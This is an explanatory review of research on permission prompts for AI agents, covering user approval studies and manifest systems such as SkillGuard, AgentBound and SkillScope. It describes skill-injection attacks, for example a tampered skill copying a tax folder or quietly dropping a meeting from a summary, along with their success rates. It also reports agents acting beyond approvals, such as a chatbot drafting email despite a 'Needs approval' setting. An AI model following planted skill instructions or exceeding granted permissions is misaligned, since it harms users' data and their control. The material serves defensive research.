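Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

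Felt's team found that people claimed less caution when researchers asked for details, so 47.7% is probably too high. But the survey also suggests that people sensibly save their attention for riskier requests. About three-quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 67.3% were less willing to allow something that did not fit the task. If they behave as they say, they are more likely to notice a dangerous command that looks like a deletion than one that looks like routine work.

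### Everyday requests in plain words

Another experiment from August 2026 produced a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant took 18 actions, 11 of which the assigned tasks required. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included reading the person's bank transactions and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

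Each person used one of three systems. The first asked the person about every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and asked the person about the rest. In the third, people set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| System | People | Average prompts per person | Excess actions blocked |
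|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated review with escalation | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The 53.9% for automated review reflects people's decisions, not how well the model detected excess actions. The model, which could not block anything, referred ten actions to people, including all seven excess ones, and people approved almost half of those seven. If it could have blocked the actions it flagged, it would have stopped every excess action, but also three actions that the tasks required, including a $35 ride to the airport.

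In this arrangement, a person makes the final decision on what a reviewer flags, and here those decisions removed much of the protection. People who saw 10 prompts were no better at refusing excess actions than those who saw 18, so reducing the number of prompts alone did not make people more careful. However, the sessions were short, so neither group had much time to get tired.

The standing rules did worst mainly because people left most of them undecided, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140. Of the 245 excess actions this group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them.

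Reading private information is the clearest case. Both actions of that kind were excess, so choosing "never" would have had no downside, though people couldn't know that in advance. Only ten of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests they received.

People with standing rules approved more of these prompts than the other groups, and the reason is unclear. Those who had chosen "never" for a type of request no longer saw it, so the people still answering were probably more permissive to begin with. That can't fully explain the difference, because the group blocked fewer excess actions even with the "never" rules counted. Some people may have felt that each answer mattered less once they had set rules. All three groups felt about equally in control.

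Yan is the study's only author, and no other team has repeated it. The software first assigned people to the three systems at random, but Yan later recruited more people for the standing rules alone, which weakens the comparison. The result was similar among the 94 people originally assigned at random. The rules blocked 25 percentage points less than asking about every action, although only 16 of them had used the rules.

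Excess actions were also not necessarily harmful. When the assistant wanted to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of the people asked to approve each action allowed it, perhaps because they thought it helpful. Excluding that action raises the group's refusal rate from 59.6% to about 68%.

### Why one study found 60% and the other 14%

The two experiments differed in almost everything that earlier research on prompts suggests would matter. In Yan's scripted day, seven of 18 requests were excess, so people had regular practice at saying no. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts.

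Yan's participants also read requests such as "Read your private messages", along with the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas a tester had to work out what a shell command would do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative of the formats it compares.

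Users can't always tell what a command will do, even when it is short. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and people's files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those, and in 31 the prompt had not given them enough information to decide.

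The two groups also had different tasks. Anthropic's testers were trying to get through coding work, while Yan's participants only had to supervise. Before starting, Yan's participants had also answered questions about an assistant that did things they "didn't ask" for, which must have alerted some of them to look for such things.

Tiredness can't explain most of the difference, since testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session still refused it only about 17% of the time. Neither study varied rarity, wording and divided attention separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. Showing half of the testers a plain description beside each command would be a good first step toward separating them.

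A laboratory study of code review supports the idea that people miss what they can't easily see, even with few interruptions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. People found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to do so, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. When a failed check revealed the problem, they readily recognised that the code was wrong.

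People who had just seen such a failure were more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit the finding that Busse's participants were cautious only briefly after losing money. They also suggest that one failure would not keep someone attentive through many later prompts.

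### Predicting a person's answers and reusing them

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed five commercial agents in mid-2026 and found that people often had to choose between answering frequent prompts and accepting an automated reviewer that offered little explanation or control. Researchers have tried to find an option in between by applying each answer to more than one request.

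Software can predict how a person would answer a permission request, as Wijesekera's team did for phone permissions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of personal data the assistant asked to share with a tool, people chose whether to share it and whether the assistant should ask again. The team then built a predictor that combined a language model, which was given some of the person's earlier answers, with a program that looked for other people with similar answers.

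The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. A program that approved everything would have been right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers in the test were approvals. With none of a person's earlier answers to learn from, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than a program that approved everything. Answers from one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

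Wu, Yang and colleagues also tested a version that decided only when it was confident and left the rest to the person. Its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of requests. The test excluded "ask me next time" answers, so it left out the cases people were least certain about.

As with the phone classifier, a correct prediction could still repeat a person's mistake, and participants made many. The researchers had included some data that the task did not need, and when participants wrongly believed it was needed, they shared it 78% of the time. If a deceptive skill led someone to share one document, the predictor could learn to share similar ones without asking.

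The other way is to let people approve a limited group of actions at once. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a research system that does this for agents that use outside tools. When an agent tries to search a folder, an ordinary prompt might offer "Always Allow" for the whole search tool, which would cover every folder on the computer. ConLeash instead lets the user allow searches only in that folder, or in the folder that contains it, and prompts again if the agent goes outside the chosen limits.

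Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary set of prompts on comparable tasks. They chose "Always Allow" for 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. The agent needed no new prompt for 41.9% of its actions because earlier approvals covered them. Only three of the 16 had said beforehand that they read prompts carefully, which is a reason to ask people for fewer and narrower decisions.

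The ConLeash results show which approvals people chose and how they felt about them. They don't include a catch rate, and 16 people would be too few to give a reliable one. But they help interpret Yan's study, where people avoided committing to a rule in more than four out of five cases. Yan's rules covered actions ranging from cancelling a duplicate file to deleting an old work record, while with ConLeash, people decided about a particular folder or recipient as they looked at a real request. People may be more willing to decide in advance when the question is that specific.

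A person using the notes skill could allow the agent to save files in `meetings`. If someone later edited the skill to copy the `tax` folder to `shared`, the agent would have to ask again with a prompt that names the `tax` folder, even if the person had never seen the edit.

Li, Khabra and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions and compared ConLeash with Claude Code's auto mode. By their count, the agents had exceeded the limits of an earlier approval 291 times. ConLeash detected 278 of these and auto mode blocked six. They defined those limits the same way ConLeash does, so the test favoured their own system. Auto mode looks for dangerous actions, and most of the 291 were not obviously dangerous.

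The contrast with auto mode's 89% in Anthropic's study is still useful. Auto mode allowed one action that deleted a folder in a different project from the one the person had been working on. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the person wanted, which a reviewer that looks mainly for destructive commands may not determine. Such a reviewer could have equal difficulty recognising a skill that quietly collects more files than it should.

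### Approving the skill itself

All of these studies concern what an agent does once it is working. There appears to be no published experiment in which people decide whether to install or activate a skill. Research on agent permission prompts of any kind is very new. In October 2026, Salerno and colleagues wrote that no earlier study had looked at how developers decide on individual requests. Their own study covers requests for file changes, commands and access to data.

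Applying the existing results to Gemini CLI's activation prompt is therefore guesswork, but some of the guesses are fairly safe. Like the command in Anthropic's study, a malicious skill would be a rare exception among requests that people have learned to accept. Activation also looks low-risk, since the prompt asks for permission to load some text and read a folder, and 98.1% of the developers in Salerno's survey were more willing to grant access when it was read-only.

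The plain wording of Gemini CLI's prompt would help less than plain wording did in Yan's study, where the on-screen text described the excess action itself. Gemini CLI's prompt looks the same for a harmless skill and a harmful copy of it, so on average people would refuse the copy no more often than the original.

An experiment could test how much it helps to show people a skill's instructions. Some participants would see today's prompt and others the text of SKILL.md, with a harmful line planted in a few of the skills. The experiment would also have to count how many harmless skills people rejected. The rejection rate for Claude's plans gives some reason to think that showing the instructions would help, since they are also prose about a task the person cares about. But Yan's requests were a single line each, and a typical SKILL.md is several hundred words long.

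## Tests of Android-style permission manifests for agent skills

A typical SKILL.md is too long to read at every prompt, and reading it doesn't limit what the skill can do. A manifest would be shorter, and it could limit the skill if the platform enforced it, as Android does for apps. Li and colleagues recommend Android-like permissions to close the gap they described between what people approve and what a skill can have an agent do. Several research teams have built systems of this kind.

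ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of AI add-on that OpenAI shut down in April 2024, could perform only the operations listed in their manifests. According to Li and colleagues, few developers adopted them, partly because writing the manifest required programming expertise. Anyone who can write instructions can make a skill, so requiring a manifest would bring back some of that difficulty.

### How SkillGuard checks an action

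*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) copies much of Android's design. A skill's author chooses permissions from a fixed list and puts them in a manifest. Each entry names a capability, such as reading files, and an effect (allow, deny or ask the user to confirm). An entry can also include constraints, such as which files it covers.

This invented manifest, in SkillGuard's format, is for a skill that reads a calendar file and writes a summary of the week to another file.

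```json
{
  "skill_metadata": { "name": "week-ahead" },
  "permissions": [
    {
      "capability": "file.read",
      "effect": "confirm",
      "constraints": { "resource_scope": ["calendar.ics"] }
    },
    {
      "capability": "file.write",
      "effect": "confirm",
      "constraints": { "resource_scope": ["week.md"] }
    }
  ]
}
```

When the agent tries to open `calendar.ics`, SkillGuard intercepts the action and looks for a matching entry. The first entry matches, so SkillGuard asks the user to allow the action once, allow it for the session, or deny it. Allowing it for the session stops further prompts about reading `calendar.ics`, but the constraint still prevents the agent from reading other files. Writing `week.md` needs a separate approval.

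SkillGuard denies by default. If someone edited the skill to copy the `tax` folder, no entry would cover that folder, so SkillGuard would block the action even if the model had accepted the new instruction. Claude Code's `allowed-tools` field, by contrast, doesn't restrict the tools it leaves out. (The SkillGuard paper is inconsistent about undeclared actions. One passage has the system ask the user about them, but in the tests it blocked them.)

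Shell commands are harder to check because one command can read files, install software and contact a website. SkillGuard has a second model read the command and any scripts it refers to, and work out which permissions they need. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command. SkillGuard's enforcement therefore depends partly on a model's judgement, while Android's permission checks do not.

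### What the tests found

Pan and colleagues first checked whether their list of permissions was broad enough for real skills. They collected 1,260 skills from SkillsMP, 20 from each of its 63 categories, and noted every kind of thing the instructions told an agent to act on, such as a file or a website. The list covered 1,407 of the 1,408 mentions. The mentions came from 784 skills, and the other 476 contained no explicit instruction of this kind.

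The 99.93% coverage means authors would almost always find a suitable entry on the list. It doesn't measure whether they would declare everything their skills do, which few skill authors manage with today's optional field. A list can also achieve high coverage by being vague. For example, SkillGuard's permission to call an external service covers both a calendar provider and an attacker's server.

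The security test used 50 skills from SkillInject, a public collection that pairs safe skills with copies containing harmful instructions. Some of the instructions are obvious, and others blend into the skill's ordinary text. Two of the researchers wrote manifests for the safe skills, and the team then ran the harmful copies under those manifests. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without SkillGuard first, then with it.

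| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78%, 54% | 56%, 36% | 92.9%, 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24%, 6% | 48%, 14% | 97.6%, 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4%, 2% | 6%, 4% | 70.7%, 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3%, 20.7% | 36.7%, 18.0% | 87.1%, 80.6% |

Results differed widely between agents. Of the 58 attacks that succeeded despite SkillGuard, 45 were on Gemini CLI. Claude Code resisted nearly all attacks even without SkillGuard, partly because it was cautious and partly because it often failed to finish complicated tasks, including harmful ones. The team did not test the largest models because of the cost, so these rates are weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed against the strongest agents.

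Codex CLI gained the most protection, but it completed eight fewer of its 41 legitimate tasks, probably because the manifests left out permissions those tasks needed. The researchers had inspected the skills and could run them before writing the manifests. Ordinary skill authors would presumably leave out more, giving their users a reason to turn the system off.

SkillGuard also used 24.7% more tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. With SkillGuard, Codex CLI took nearly twice as long on average, while Claude Code took 43% less time because it tended to stop when SkillGuard refused an action.

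### Why about a fifth of the attacks still succeeded

Pan and colleagues distinguish two ways a skill can affect an agent. On the action plane, the skill has the agent do something, such as open a file or contact a website. On the context plane, its text changes how the agent reasons about the task. A permission check can block an action, but it can't detect whether the reasoning behind a permitted action has been corrupted.

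Suppose a dishonest edit made the agent leave one meeting out of the weekly summary. The agent would still read `calendar.ics` and write `week.md`, so both checks would pass and the user would get a misleading summary. SkillGuard has a permission for loading outside text into the model's context, which can block a document entirely. But SkillGuard doesn't check what a permitted document, or the skill's own instructions, will lead the model to do.

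Other attacks succeeded by using a declared permission for a purpose the user did not want. Wei and Xiong (2026) argue in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that this is a general weakness of permissions, since permission to send email doesn't specify which email. They propose that platforms instead authorise effects for a particular task, such as disclosing one document to one person. Their model is theoretical, and they have not measured how it works in practice.

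Pan and colleagues suggest the smaller change of limiting network permissions to named websites. This would stop some misuse of declared permissions but wouldn't prevent misleading summaries. They don't report how many successful attacks were of each kind, so it is unclear how much the change would reduce the remaining fifth.

### Manifests for tool servers and permissions for a single task

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applied Android-style manifests to tool servers, programs that give agents access to resources such as databases and web search. The manifest declares general capabilities, such as reading files, and a consent dialog narrows each one to a particular folder or web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that blocks all other access.

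The container resembles Android's sandbox more closely than SkillGuard does, because it restricts the server whatever the model does. It added less than a millisecond to ordinary operations. But like SkillGuard, it is weak against attacks that stay within the declared permissions, and it doesn't cover a skill that directs the agent's own shell.

To save developers work, the team had language models write manifests from the code of 296 popular servers. It asked developers about only 96 servers and got no answer for 74% of those. Developers accepted 17 manifests and rejected four, which the team reports as 80.9% correct. In a separate check of 48 servers, 28 of the generated manifests matched ones researchers had written by hand. Most errors in the others were missing capabilities, which would break a feature but not expose data.

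*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judges each action against the user's current request instead of a fixed manifest. A skill may email `week.md` to a colleague if the user asked to share the summary, but the same email is excessive if the user only wanted to see it. SkillScope counts an action as excessive if the request doesn't authorise it or if the agent can complete the task without it. To test the second condition, it runs the skill again with the action removed.

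The team found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6%. In 5,541 of these skills, at least some of the excessive actions came from the written instructions. SkillScope rewrites a skill so that the agent takes these actions only when the request requires them. In a test on 95 skills, this reduced excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks. When the actions were deleted instead, the agent completed only 144 of those tasks.

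SkillScope treats the user's request as consent, so the user doesn't have to read a list of permissions. This is similar to the camera button in the design by Roesner's team, except that a model has to interpret the request. The new conditions are mostly extra text in SKILL.md, and the agent sometimes overlooked them among the other instructions, whereas Android blocks an app from doing anything that requires a permission it doesn't have.

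### Frequent prompts or hidden review

SkillGuard could interrupt people often. About 53% of the permissions Pan's team classified were "dangerous", the level that triggers a prompt, and the manifests in their security test averaged 7.4 permissions. If the same mix applied there, a typical skill would cause about four prompts in a session, even if the user always allowed the action for the whole session. Five skills would cause about 20, more than the 17 or so permission requests that participants in Bonné's Android study answered in six weeks.

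Michael and Roesner found that designers have trouble reducing prompts without giving something else up. Of the 21 proposals they reviewed, 12 tried to reduce the user's work, for example by predicting permissions from the user's request, and 12 had enforcement that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. Only five did both, and none of those five defined its rules formally, which would make the rules easier to check.

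The five commercial agents tended either to prompt users constantly or to give them little or no control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and could use Gmail there without asking.

The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when its "Needs approval" setting was on. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but people who choose that setting would reasonably believe they were making decisions that a model was making for them. The only stricter option was to block the tool completely.

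Withdrawing a permission could be difficult too. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the researchers found no setting that removed an old session's access to a folder. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let people change or revoke permissions later. Products like Cowork change quickly, so some of the problems may have been fixed.

### Whether anyone would read the manifest

No users took part in the SkillGuard tests, and the test setup automatically approved every request that a manifest declared. In AgentBound's security tests, one tester gave all the consent. SkillScope's tests on commercial agents ran without prompts.

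Pan and colleagues argue that their results understate SkillGuard's protection because a real user might refuse a suspicious request, but users might also refuse something the task needs. If SkillGuard asked about undeclared actions instead of blocking them, users who approved as readily as Anthropic's testers could let through attacks that SkillGuard blocked in the tests.

A larger gap is that the harmful skills ran under honest manifests. This fairly tests tampering by someone who can't change a skill's manifest. But a dishonest author would also write the manifest, and could declare every permission the attack needed. SkillGuard would then allow the attack, and the user would be protected only if someone noticed that the manifest was too broad.

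Android's first permission list failed because few people read or understood it. These tests provide no evidence that more people would read or understand entries such as `external_api.call`. SkillGuard's manifest can include a plain-language message, but the skill's author would write that too.

A manifest could be useful even if users never read it. A marketplace could reject a calendar skill that requests access to passwords, much as Google restricted which apps could read text messages. A platform could also ask for approval again when an update adds a permission, as Chrome does for permissions that carry a warning. None of these teams tested either use.
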